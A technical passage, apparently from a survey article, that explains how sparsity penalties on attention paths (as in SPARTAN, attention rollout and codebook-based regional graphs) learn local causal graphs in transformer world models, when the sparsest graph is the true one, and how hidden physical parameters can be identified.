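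The path penalty can favour a graph with too many parents, because it counts paths rather than parents. A network that reads from the true cause in three layers has three paths from one parent. If it could predict equally well by reading once from each of two proxies, it would have only two paths, and the penalty would favour the graph with the extra, wrong parent. Baumgartner and colleagues' theory requires the learned graph to have no more arrows than the true one, but their training loss adds up paths. There are always at least as many paths between tokens as arrows, so a low path count guarantees a sparse graph, but the graph with the fewest arrows may not have the fewest paths.

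### Multiplying attention weights after training

A product of layers can also serve only to read the graph, without entering the training objective. Ebersberger penalises attention weights layer by layer and computes a running product for analysis,

$$\eta_l=\eta_{l-1}\sum_h \alpha^{(l,h)},\qquad \eta_0=I,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The identity matrix appears only at the start, so the product leaves out the residual connections in each layer. Often this does no harm, because the penalty exempts a token's attention to itself and so encourages weight to move there. But suppose a token in the second layer puts 0.95 of its weight on another token and 0.05 on itself. The threshold of 0.1 deletes the weight on itself, and everything the token gathered in the first layer disappears from the product, although the residual connection still carries it. The formula as printed also puts later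 layers on the right. If rows stand for the reading tokens, as in the usual attention formula, this traces the layers in the wrong order, which changed the graph in the three-ball example.

Ebersberger compared the number of connections in $\eta$ with the number the mazes require. The ideal for 82 tokens is 82 connections when the agent turns, since each token depends only on itself. It is 84 when the agent moves forward, because the agent's cell and the cell in front of it must exchange information. On unseen mazes, the graphs from a model trained on four mazes with 20% of the data were often close to the ideal, but far from exact. The distribution of connection counts peaked near 84, with a long tail beyond 120. For forward moves alone, it peaked at around 90.

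The best-known earlier product of this kind is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed for analysing ordinary language models. They average the attention weights over heads, mix them equally with the identity matrix and multiply the results across layers:

$$\hat A^{l}=0.5\,\alpha^{l}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\cdots\hat A^{2}\hat A^{1}.$$

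*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that rollout amounts to multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the path matrix, but rollout treats the weights as shares of information, and each row adds up to one. Suppose that, in the first relay example, each reading token puts all its attention on the token it reads from, and the others attend only to themselves. Token 1's row is then 1, 1, 1 in the path matrix and 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 in rollout. With real softmax weights, no share is zero, so rollout ranks the inputs without ruling any out. It also leaves the model unchanged, whereas SPARTAN's penalty shapes the paths during training.

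Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between this change and the last layer's raw attention weights averaged 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, where they compared the weights with a gradient-based measure, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions, including that attention alone describes how information changes between layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out that normalisation and the small neural networks between attention layers also transform each token's vector.

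### What a path proves

Those other transformations preserve the path matrix's zeros because they act on each token separately. After the first layer, a token's vector depends only on its own input and the inputs of the tokens it attended to. The small network that follows can change the vector in complicated ways but cannot add information from other tokens. The same holds in every later layer. So if $\bar A_{ij}=0$ and closed gates do not leak, input $j$ has no influence on output $i$.

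This argument is older than transformer world models. Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015), in *MADE*, multiplied a network's weights by fixed masks of zeros and ones so that each output could depend only on inputs earlier in a chosen order. To prove that this worked, they multiplied the masks together, which gives the number of paths from each input to each output, and showed that this number was zero for every forbidden pair. Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, multiplied the absolute values of the weights instead of masks to learn causal graphs. They state the result in one direction only, that a zero in the product means the output does not depend on the input.

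A path between two tokens does not guarantee that one influences the other, because the network can discard the information the path carries. In the first three-ball example, token 2 might store ball 3's position in one part of its vector and its own velocity in another. If token 1's value matrix in the second layer picks out only the velocity, and that part has not changed, no information about ball 3 reaches token 1, but the path matrix still lists ball 3 as a parent of ball 1.

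Two paths can also cancel. Suppose token 1 receives ball 3's position $x$ directly and $-x$ through token 2. The entry is 2, but the contributions add up to zero wherever ball 3 is. Counting paths cannot detect this because it ignores the sign of each contribution.

A larger entry does not mean a stronger influence either. Pitis and colleagues show that in a simple network whose activation functions have slopes of at most 1, the product of the absolute weights is an upper limit on how much a small change in an input can change an output. They apply the idea to attention weights as an approximation, but the limit no longer holds because the values can magnify what the weights pass on. With SPARTAN's gates, the entries leave out the attention weights, so a single path can have more influence than ten others.

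The sparsity penalty pushes the network to close paths it does not use, so the remaining paths are more likely to matter, but some unused paths stay open. Ebersberger, whose penalty works layer by layer, occasionally found connections between cells far from the agent, and these connections usually had no effect on the prediction.

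## Setting the strength of the penalty

How many unused paths stay open depends on how heavily the training objective weighs them against prediction error. The simplest objective fixes that weight in advance:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}+w\,|\bar A|\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, $|\bar A|$ is the number of paths (the sum of the path matrix's entries) and $w$ is the weight. If $w$ is close to zero, unused paths cost almost nothing and the graph stays dense. If $w$ is too large, the cheapest solution is to close every gate and accept bad predictions. Lei and colleagues found SPARTAN sensitive to this choice, and a high weight left the model with no connections at all.

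### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

The range of useful weights between these two failures can be narrow. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) put a similar penalty on gates that switch off parts of an image classifier. As the weight increased over several orders of magnitude, more than 80% of the network stayed active, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%.

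Such jumps may occur because minimizing a weighted sum of error and edge count can skip intermediate solutions. Suppose a network can reach an error of 0 with 100 edges, 0.6 with 50 edges, or 1 with 10 edges, and each edge adds $w$ to the total. The total is lowest with 100 edges when $w$ is below about 0.011 and with 10 edges when it is above, so no weight selects the network with 50 edges.

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes repeated training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, needed seven full runs to bring one network to 50% density by trial and error. Lei and colleagues' traffic model took up to two weeks to train on four GPUs, so seven runs could take about three months. A weight that works on one dataset may not work on another, because it depends on the units of the error. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies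 the squared error by 10,000, which makes the same penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the error.

A fixed weight can still be good enough for a small problem. Ebersberger used one for mazes, and Draye and colleagues used one to train a toy model to add two-digit numbers.

### A target for the prediction error

Lei and colleagues avoid choosing the weight by using the fact that removing a non-causal edge should not make predictions worse. They look for the network with the fewest expected paths among those that predict well enough:

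$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar A|\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]\le\tau.$$

The target loss $\tau$ is the largest prediction error the sparse model may have. It is set to the error of a fully connected model trained beforehand. Gallego-Posada and colleagues do the reverse, limiting the share of open gates and minimising the error. Their approach suits compression, where an engineer knows how small the model must be, but the right number of edges in a causal graph isn't known in advance.

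Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, had already applied a constraint of this kind to edges. They took a trained network that passes messages along a given graph and looked for the fewest edges that kept its output within a tolerance. In one artificial task, the network had to determine whether a graph had more edges of one colour than of another. When they fitted the gates separately to each example, the method found only 26% of the edges that mattered, because a single edge of the winning colour was enough to reproduce the answer. When one function computed the gates for all examples, without access to the answer, the method found all of them. SPARTAN's gates are of this safer kind because they depend only on the current state, not on the next state that the model has to predict.

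To solve the constrained problem, Lei and colleagues turn it into a min–max problem with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar A|\big]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]-\tau\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the error rather than the path count, so a large $\lambda$ means a weak sparsity penalty. Dividing the expression by $\lambda$ gives $(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]-\tau)+\mathbb{E}[|\bar A|]/\lambda$, which is minimized by the same $\theta$ and has $1/\lambda$ in place of the old weight $w$. Lei and colleagues train on the divided expression because its value is more stable.

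Training alternates between the network and the multiplier. The network takes a step that lowers the objective, and then $\lambda$ rises if the error is above the target and falls if it is below:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \lambda\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(\bar{\mathcal{L}}-\tau)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a moving average of the error. The exponential keeps $\lambda$ positive. With $\eta=0.1$ and an error 0.2 above the target, $\lambda$ grows by 2% per update, or about sevenfold in 100 updates. If the error then falls to 0.05 below the target, $\lambda$ takes about 139 updates to halve.

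This scheme, called GECO, comes from *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018). They applied it to variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. They minimised the information in the code while keeping the reconstruction error within a tolerance, and argued that a tolerance is easier to choose than an abstract weight because it describes the performance one wants. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) later combined the scheme with an L0 penalty. Lei and colleagues print the step size as a factor in front of the exponential instead of inside it. With a step size of 0.01, their printed formula would shrink $\lambda$ a hundredfold at every update even when the error is exactly on target, so they probably intended the form above.

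The moving average is there because each update uses only a small batch of data, whose error can be far from typical. Rezende and Viola give the old average a weight of 0.99 and the new batch a weight of 0.01. A batch whose error is 1 higher than the average raises it by only 0.01.

### Learning first, pruning second

Lei and colleagues start with a high $\lambda$, so at first training mainly reduces prediction error, and the network opens whatever edges help. Once the error drops below the target, $\lambda$ falls, the penalty gains weight and edges close. If too many edges close, the error rises above the target and $\lambda$ rises again. Draye and colleagues observed this correction while training OLMo, a language model with seven billion parameters. About 100,000 steps into training, the error spiked, and the penalty weakened automatically until the model had recovered.

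The switch between phases is delayed because $\lambda$ has to shrink from whatever value it has reached. Gallego-Posada and colleagues had a similar problem in their version, where the multiplier belongs to the sparsity constraint, and solved it by resetting the multiplier to zero whenever the network met the constraint. That would not work here, because with $\lambda=0$ the objective would contain only the path count and training would close every gate.

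The constraint also doesn't fully solve the problem of skipped compromises. For any given $\lambda$, the objective is still a weighted sum, so in the example with 100, 50 or 10 edges and a target of 0.6, no value of $\lambda$ makes the 50-edge network the best choice. The multiplier could keep oscillating, causing the network to alternate between too many edges and too few. Ramirez and colleagues show that simple alternating steps fail to converge on a one-variable problem of this type, and that adding a damping term to the multiplier's update makes them converge. SPARTAN's update has no such term. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw oscillations in their image classifiers, but these soon settled.

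### The price of an edge

The min–max objective implies a simple rule for which edges survive. Suppose an edge lies on a single path and lowers the prediction error by $\Delta$. Opening it adds 1 to the path count and subtracts $\lambda\Delta$ from the other term, so it lowers the total only if

$$\lambda\Delta>1.$$

With $\lambda=10$, an edge has to reduce the error by more than 0.1, or by more than 0.3 if it lies on three paths.

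For a local graph, we have to average this over time, since a gate can be open in some steps and closed in others. Interactions are often rare. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes everyday scenes as mostly stationary, with few objects and few interactions in each. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a collision affects a ball in 3% of steps, that the edge from the other ball reduces the error by 0.5 in those steps and by nothing in the rest, and that $\lambda=10$.

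| | Average cost | Average benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open only during collisions | $0.03\times1=0.03$ | $10\times0.03\times0.5=0.15$ | Edge stays |
| Gate always open | $1$ | $10\times0.03\times0.5=0.15$ | Edge goes |

The benefit is the same in both rows, but the penalty on the always-open edge is more than thirty times as large. Rarity doesn't affect whether the selective gate's edge stays, because it scales the penalty and the benefit equally. That edge stays as long as $\lambda$ is above 2, while the always-open edge stays only if $\lambda$ is above about 67. A model with one fixed graph can only keep the edge always open, so a penalty of this strength would remove the collision from the model altogether.

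The gate doesn't have to be perfect. If it also opened in a tenth of the quiet steps, the average penalty would be about 0.13, still less than the benefit of 0.15.

Rare interactions are still hard to learn, because the network has to learn when to open the gate. Suppose it can't yet distinguish collisions from quiet steps, so the gate is equally likely to open at every step. Raising that probability then adds 1 to the penalty for a benefit of 0.15, so training pushes the gate shut at every step. A firmly closed gate is hard to reopen, so the network has to learn to recognise collisions before $\lambda$ drops below 67.

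It also has few examples to learn from. On average, about two steps in a batch of 64 contain the collision, and one batch in seven has no such step. The edge reduces the error by 0.5 only after the rest of the network has learned to use the other ball's position and velocity, and it may not reduce the error before then. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the system with colliding balls was much harder to learn than their other three simulated systems, because its edges appear only at the moment of a collision.

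### How the target changes the graph

In practice nobody sets $\lambda$ to 10. The target determines where it ends up, and so it also determines the price of an edge.

Suppose the target is 0.02 above the lowest error the network can reach with all the true edges. The collision edge reduces the average error by $0.03\times0.5=0.015$. With this edge open and the spurious ones gone, the error is still below the target, so $\lambda$ keeps falling. Once $\lambda$ drops below 2, the gate closes even during collisions. The error rises by 0.015 but is still 0.005 below the target, so the sparse model meets the target even though the balls pass through each other in its predictions.

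Weak, steady influences are even more likely to be lost. For example, a distant magnet might affect a ball slightly at every step, so that its edge also reduces the average error by 0.015. Its gate has to be open all the time, which adds 1 to the penalty, so the edge disappears once $\lambda$ falls below 67, long before the collision edge does. Slack in the target thus removes the edges that reduce the error least for each step they are open, whether or not they are causal.

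Draye and colleagues deliberately set the target loss slightly above each model's original loss, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so this slack lets that probability fall by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. Draye and colleagues explain that a tight target can slow training, while a looser one speeds it up but may worsen performance. This trade is reasonable for their purpose, which is a simpler language model, but the same slack could remove true edges from a causal graph.

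Setting the target exactly at the dense model's error can still leave slack. If removing spurious edges makes the sparse model predict better than the dense one, the penalty can also remove true edges until the error rises back to the target. The target is also an average over all objects and steps, so better predictions for one ball can offset the error from losing an edge to another ball.

A target that is too strict causes the opposite error. If the dense model has partly memorised its training data using irrelevant tokens, the sparse model may need the same spurious edges to match it. If the sparse model can't match the dense one, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the penalty loses its effect. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. They also caution that meeting a constraint on the training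 data does not guarantee meeting it on new data.

### Keeping the gates trainable

Pruning asks a lot of a network that has just spent a long time learning to predict with dense attention. By then its attention logits may have become extreme, which leaves very small gradients for changing them. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large query–key products:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{logit}}}{LT^2}\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(e^{s^{l}_{ij}}+e^{-s^{l}_{ij}}\Big),\qquad s^{l}_{ij}=q_{l,i}^\top k_{l,j},$$

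where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $\lambda_{\text{logit}}$ a small fixed weight. The bracket equals 2 when the product is 0, about 55 when it is 4 or −4, and almost 3,000 when it is 8 or −8. The penalty therefore hardly affects moderate products but strongly discourages extreme ones. It counts towards the target along with the prediction error.

The same products control SPARTAN's gates, so the penalty should also keep it possible for closed gates to reopen. The gate probability responds about 50 times more strongly to a small change in the product at −4 than at −8. A large $\lambda_{\text{logit}}$ would therefore make the graph easier to train, but closed gates would open at random more often and closed tokens would leak more through the softmax.

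Baumgartner and colleagues tested the penalty on a system of five colliding balls, where the model also had to infer each ball's mass. They trained an ordinary transformer, without SPARTAN's gates, eight times with the penalty and eight times without. It learned to tell the masses apart only when trained with the penalty. For SPARTAN, they report that when the penalty was missing or too weak, the path count stopped falling during training and the graph stayed too dense. They conjecture that vanishing gradients in the softmax are the cause.

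Draye and colleagues use a different stabiliser, distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They add a loss term that measures how far the sparse model's predicted probabilities are from those of the original dense model. This term covers all possible tokens, whereas the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In their experience, distillation makes training more stable and helps preserve the original model's behaviour.

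Preserving behaviour is the right aim for explaining an existing language model, but in a world model it could preserve false edges in the causal graph. If the dense model's prediction for a ball changes when the ball's shadow moves, distillation rewards the sparse model for reproducing that change, and so for keeping an edge from the shadow to the ball.

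## When the sparsest graph is the true one

The methods so far all assume that, among models that predict equally well, the one with the fewest edges has the true causal graph. Researchers have proved versions of this claim under assumptions about the data, but it is easy to construct cases in which the sparsest graph is wrong.

### Scoring a graph

The argument comes from score-based causal discovery, a family of methods that give each candidate graph a number and keep the graph with the highest one. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, start from the score

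$$S(G)=\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(X;G)\big]-w\,|G|.$$

The first term is the average log-probability that the best-fitting model gives to the data $X$ when each variable may depend only on its parents in $G$. The second term charges a price $w$ for each of the graph's $|G|$ edges. Their full score adds up the first term over several experiments. If $G^*$ is the true graph, its lead over a rival $G$ is

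$$S(G^*)-S(G)=D(G)+w\,\big(|G|-|G^*|\big),$$

where the misfit $D(G)$ measures how far the true distribution is from the closest one that $G$ allows. It is zero if $G$ can reproduce the true distribution exactly.

In next-state prediction, a graph that contains every true edge and some extra ones has no misfit, but it scores worse than the true graph by $w$ for each extra edge. A graph that lacks a true edge has a positive misfit. If it also has fewer edges than the true graph, as it may, it scores worse only when $w$ is small enough. With $w=0.1$, a graph that omits one true edge and has a misfit of 0.5 scores worse by $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$.

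For causal graphs in general, this argument does not determine the direction of every arrow. If two variables are correlated, an arrow from the first to the second often fits as well as an arrow back, and both graphs have one edge. Brouillard and colleagues therefore prove only that the highest-scoring graph belongs to the same equivalence class as the true one, meaning that the two cannot be distinguished using the given kind of data. Interventions shrink the class, and if the data include a separate intervention on every variable, only the true graph remains. Next-state prediction avoids the problem. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that when every arrow runs from the current step to the next, each class contains a single graph, so observations without interventions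 are enough to identify it.

Brouillard and colleagues learn their graph with random gates and straight-through gradients, much as SPARTAN does, but each gate has its own trainable parameter and does not depend on the state. In simulated systems of 10 and 20 variables, their method did best overall of those they compared, and on real measurements of proteins in cells it did about as well as existing methods. Lei and colleagues started from this objective and made the graph depend on the current state.

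### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the true distribution. With limited data, even an irrelevant input improves the fit slightly by chance, so $w$ can also be too small. Brouillard and colleagues note that in a model with one parameter per edge, setting $w=\ln(n)/(2n)$ for $n$ samples gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For 10,000 samples this is 0.00046, about nine times the average improvement in fit from an irrelevant edge. A neural network has many parameters per edge, so an irrelevant edge can improve its fit more.

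There must also be no hidden common cause, which is an unrecorded variable that affects two or more of the recorded ones. And the data must be faithful to the graph, which means that no coincidence hides a dependence the graph contains. Brouillard and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin influences a second variable, which equals 1 with probability ¼ after tails and ¾ after heads. An intervention then swaps the two probabilities. The second variable still equals 1 half the time, so its overall distribution is unchanged even though its dependence on the coin has been reversed.

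The inputs also have to vary. If ball B sits in the same place throughout the training data, a model can predict ball A perfectly without reading from B, so the sparsest graph omits the edge from B to A even if A bounces off B.

Finally, the argument takes the list of variables as given. If an image encoder puts two balls into one object slot, a vector meant to represent a single object, no graph over the slots can show which of the two balls hit a third. Lei and colleagues assume that another model has already separated the scene into objects, and list this as a limitation of their method.

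### Where the sparsest graph is wrong

The simplest failure occurs when two inputs are near-duplicates. Suppose ball A's motion depends on ball B, and B's shadow is also a token. The prediction error is 0 if A reads from B and 0.001 if it reads from the shadow, because the shadow tracks B almost exactly. If each path adds a penalty of 0.1, the total is 0.1 for reading from B and 0.101 for reading from the shadow, so the true edge is selected. But if B's token has already read from another ball in an earlier layer, an edge from it counts as two paths. The total for reading from B is then 0.2, so the shadow is selected instead. With a target loss that has a slack of 0.01, both models meet the target, and the one with fewer paths is selected.

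The problem is worse when a single variable can stand in for several causes. Suppose two magnets pull on a steel ball and a gauge displays their total pull. The ball's true parents include both magnets, but a model that uses the gauge instead predicts just as well with one edge fewer, so the penalty selects the wrong graph however small $w$ is. This case violates faithfulness, since the magnets provide no further information about the ball's next state once the gauge reading is known. Interventions would expose the error, because a model that relies on the gauge would predict badly in any recorded steps where someone had jammed it.

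A hidden common cause produces an edge that no penalty can remove without harming predictions. Suppose a gust of wind reaches boat A one step before boat B, and the data contain the boats' velocities but not the wind. A's current velocity then predicts B's next one better than anything else in the data. The improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty on the edge from A to B, even though tying A to the dock would leave B's motion unchanged. A traffic signal missing from the data could have the same effect on two cars that respond to it one after the other.

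Some true influences are also too weak to pay for themselves. The theorems say that the sparsest graph is correct if $w$ is "small enough", and the proof by Hwang and colleagues shows how small:

$$w\ \le\ \frac{D_{\min}}{N(N+M)+1},$$

where $N$ is the number of state variables, $M$ the number of action variables, and $D_{\min}$ the smallest misfit of any graph that lacks a true edge and has fewer edges than the true graph. With three balls and one action, the denominator is 13, so a smallest misfit of 0.026 requires a price of at most 0.002. The bound is cautious because it allows for a rival that saves on every possible edge at once.

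Hwang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001 in all their experiments. If a model's predictions are Gaussian with a fitted variance, an influence has to explain about 0.2% of the variance that the other inputs leave unexplained to outweigh the penalty. This threshold is lenient, but nobody can verify that a given $w$ satisfies the bound, because $D_{\min}$ depends on the true graph.

### One graph for each region of the state space

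Hwang and colleagues extend the argument to local graphs by dividing the state space into regions and learning one graph for each. An encoder network turns the current state and action into a vector. The method looks up the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of learned vectors, and a second network converts that entry into a probability for each possible edge. States with the same entry form a region and share a graph. The model draws a graph from these probabilities and predicts each variable from its parents alone. Training adjusts the codebook, the graphs and the predictions together, with a fixed penalty for each edge.

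The method learns one global graph when it has a single entry. If every state had its own entry, it would correspond to methods like SPARTAN, which infer a graph from each state separately.

Three proven results hold for the highest-scoring solution when the sparsity penalty is small enough. If the regions are fixed in advance, the best graph for each region is its true local graph. If the method also chooses the regions, it picks the division whose graphs have the fewest edges on average. If the state space consists of several regions with different graphs, and the codebook has at least as many entries as there are regions, the learned regions match the true ones, although several entries may share one true region.

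The second result follows from the first. Once every region has its true graph, all divisions predict equally well, so their scores differ only in the number of edges. For example, a household robot might be in a building with ten objects, four of them in its room. The door is closed half the time, and then only those four can affect the robot. Dividing the states by whether the lights are on leaves ten edges in each region. Dividing them by whether the door is open leaves ten edges when it is open and four when it is closed, an average of seven, so the second division scores better.

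These results need stronger assumptions than the global version, because faithfulness must hold within every region. It may fail, for example, where two cars that usually move independently drive in lockstep in a queue, making their states nearly identical. Having too many regions can also be a problem. For sixteen billiard balls, allowing at most one collision per step gives 121 graphs, one for each of the 120 pairs and one for no collision. The codebook in the main experiments had 16 entries. With too few entries, the method still finds the division with the fewest edges on average, but that division has to combine some situations that have different graphs.

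Letting the graph depend on the state can also conceal an influence. Suppose a lamp is on at the next step exactly when its switch is on now. If one region contains all states with the switch on and another contains all states with it off, the lamp's next state is constant within each region, so neither graph needs an edge from the switch to the lamp. The first theorem still holds, because the switch does not vary within either region, but the graphs do not show that the switch controls the lamp. The theorem about regions excludes such cases by assuming that no part of a true region has a sparser graph than the whole region.

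State-dependent gates have a similar loophole. A transformer could predict that the lamp is off by default and open the gate from the switch only when the switch is on. If the switch is on half the time, this halves the average penalty without reducing accuracy. The sparsest graph would lack the edge from the switch to the lamp whenever the switch is off, even though flipping the switch would turn on the lamp.

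Hwang and colleagues tested their method in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent has to bring ten coloured nodes to target colours, and recolouring one node changes others. Each node normally depends on all the nodes before it, but while the first node is red, it is the only earlier node that matters. In the tests, the first node was always red and the observations of some nodes were corrupted, so a model that still used irrelevant nodes received misleading inputs. In the second environment, a robot arm has to reach a moving ball near a box, and the box attracts the ball only if both are red. At test time, one of them was black and the box was in a position it had never occupied in training.

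| Model | Nodes: reward in training | Nodes: reward with two corrupted | Nodes: accuracy with two corrupted | Magnets: test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 19.0 | 6.5 | 31% | 0.9 |
| Learned global graph | 19.0 | 9.4 | 36% | 1.1 |
| True global graph | 19.6 | 7.8 | 34% | 1.0 |
| Separate graph for each state | 19.3 | 11.0 | 42% | 1.3 |
| One graph per region | 19.3 | 15.3 | 66% | 4.8 |

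The figures are averages over eight runs, and random guessing would get the colour right 20% of the time. The models performed almost identically in training. In the tests, even the true global graph helped little, because it includes edges that no longer mattered. The regional graphs helped much more, but the agent's reward was still well below its training level. The magnet result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0. With six corrupted nodes, accuracy fell to 49% with the regional graphs, compared with 46% for the best method with a global graph.

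Codebook size mattered little above two entries. With two corrupted nodes, the average reward was between 15.0 and 16.1 for codebooks of 4 to 32 entries. With a two-entry codebook, it was 13.4 and less stable, because states kept switching between the entries during training. The theorems don't cover such training problems, since they describe the best possible solution and not the one that training finds.

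### Recovering a system's hidden parameters

Baumgartner and colleagues use sparsity for a different purpose. They assume the state variables are known and ask whether a model can recover the parameters that govern them, such as masses, damping coefficients or spring strengths. The parameters are constant within a trajectory but differ between trajectories. An encoder summarises a whole trajectory in a few numbers, the learned parameters, and a decoder has to reproduce the trajectory from its first state and those numbers.

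Good predictions alone don't guarantee meaningful parameters. In their example, a parameter $\theta_0$ affects only the state variable $x_0$, and $\theta_1$ affects only $x_1$. A model could instead learn the mixtures

$$\hat\theta_0=\tfrac12(\theta_0+\theta_1),\qquad \hat\theta_1=\tfrac12(\theta_0-\theta_1).$$

If the true values are 0.6 and 0.2, the learned ones are 0.4 and 0.2. The model can still predict perfectly, because $\theta_0$ is the sum of the learned parameters and $\theta_1$ is their difference. But each state variable now depends on both learned parameters, so the graph has four edges instead of two, and a limit of two edges rules it out.

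Sparsity can't rule out every mixture, and a graphical criterion determines when it does. Write $\mathrm{Ch}(i)$ for the children of parameter $i$, the state variables it affects, and $\mathrm{Pa}(a)$ for the parameters that affect variable $a$. The criterion is

$$\bigcap_{a\in \mathrm{Ch}(i)}\mathrm{Pa}(a)=\{i\}\qquad\text{for every parameter } i.$$

A parameter meets the criterion if no other parameter affects everything that it affects. Suppose four masses are joined by six springs, one for each pair. Each spring affects the two masses it joins, and no other spring affects both of them, so the criterion holds for every spring even though there are more parameters than objects.

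The condition fails for a single particle on a spring with separate horizontal and vertical damping, $c_x$ and $c_y$. The spring strength $k$ affects motion in both directions and meets the condition. But $c_x$ affects only horizontal motion, which $k$ also affects. The model could therefore store $c_x+k$ in place of $c_x$. It would then recover $c_x$ by subtracting $k$, which is already an input to the horizontal prediction, so the mixture adds no edge.

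Local graphs can resolve this. Suppose the spring goes slack near the origin. In that region, horizontal motion depends on $c_x$ alone, but a model that had stored $c_x+k$ would still need $k$ to recover it, which adds an edge. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that the local criterion is an intersection over all regions $l$ of the state space as well:

$$\bigcap_{l}\ \bigcap_{a\in \mathrm{Ch}_l(i)}\mathrm{Pa}_l(a)=\{i\}\qquad\text{for every parameter } i.$$

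A region in which a parameter affects nothing places no constraint on it. For the particle, neither region is enough by itself, but together they separate all three parameters:

| Parameter | Spring taut | Spring slack | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal damping | $c_x, k$ | $c_x$ | $c_x$ |
| Vertical damping | $c_y, k$ | $c_y$ | $c_y$ |
| Spring strength | $k$ | no constraint | $k$ |

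Extra regions can only shrink the intersection, so local graphs never identify fewer parameters than the global graph. The difference is large for colliding balls. The global graph connects every mass to every ball, so it does not distinguish the masses from one another. A collision between balls 1 and 2 narrows the candidates for the first mass to masses 1 and 2, and a collision between balls 1 and 3 narrows them to masses 1 and 3, which leaves only mass 1 in the intersection.

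The theorem also requires that the learned model predict perfectly and have no more edges than the true system. Each edge needs an effect that the data can distinguish from the effects of other edges. If two springs act on an object in the same way, only their combined strength affects its motion. Strengths of 3 and 5 produce the same motion as 4 and 4, so no amount of data can separate them. Elastic collisions have a similar problem, because they depend on the ratio of the masses. In the simulation, a ball's radius is proportional to its mass, which probably avoids the problem by giving each mass another effect.

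The last condition, path connectedness, requires that trajectories link all parts of the state space. Suppose some cubes on a table are red and others blue, and colour is part of the state. Since a cube never changes colour, no trajectory links its red states to its blue ones, so a model could encode mass differently for red and blue cubes.

The proof combines these conditions. Connected trajectories force the translation between learned and true parameters to be the same in every state. Because both models make the same predictions, the chain rule relates their sensitivities:

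$$\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial\hat\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\hat\theta}.$$

With enough variation, the terms in this product can't cancel everywhere, so each true edge must reappear in the learned graph after a suitable relabelling of the parameters. Since the learned graph has no more edges than the true one, the two graphs must match. The criterion then rules out any remaining mixture, so each learned parameter corresponds to exactly one true parameter, up to their order and a smooth, reversible change of scale.

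### Tests on four simulated systems

Baumgartner and colleagues tested the theory on four systems. The set of four masses and six springs satisfies the global criterion, and so does a pair of equally damped particles, only one of which is on a spring. The other two systems, the particle whose spring goes slack and a box of five colliding balls, satisfy only the local criterion.

They compared SPARTAN as the decoder with a dense network, a network that learns one global graph, and a transformer without a sparsity penalty. They trained each model on each system with eight random seeds. To score a run, they fitted small networks to predict each true parameter from each learned parameter separately, kept the best match for each true parameter, and averaged the squared correlations. A score of 1 means that each true parameter can be predicted perfectly from a single learned parameter.

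On the two systems that satisfy the global criterion, SPARTAN and the global-graph network consistently scored close to 1, while the dense network and the transformer scored lower and varied more. The global-graph network only partly recovered the parameters for the particle with the slack spring, and both it and the dense network failed on the colliding balls. SPARTAN scored highly on all four systems. The models had similar prediction errors throughout, so the differences in score do not come from some models modelling the motion better.

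The transformer without the sparsity penalty also scored highly on the colliding balls, although it still had the penalty on extreme attention logits and failed without it. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that softmax already favours sparse attention enough in simple situations, as Pitis and colleagues had argued. The colliding balls are therefore weak evidence for the sparsity penalty, even though they are the clearest case for local graphs. The main evidence for the penalty comes from the other systems, where the transformer was less reliable.

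The score also does not check that the correspondence is one-to-one. The two-particle system technically violates path connectedness, since damping slows the free particle but never reverses it. A model can therefore encode the same damping differently for leftward and rightward motion, and such many-to-one encodings did appear. Also penalising the edges between state variables restored a one-to-one encoding.

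In the same system, raising one of SPARTAN's learned parameters by hand weakened the spring and left the free particle's path unchanged, whereas changing a parameter of the dense network altered the motion in ways that were hard to interpret.

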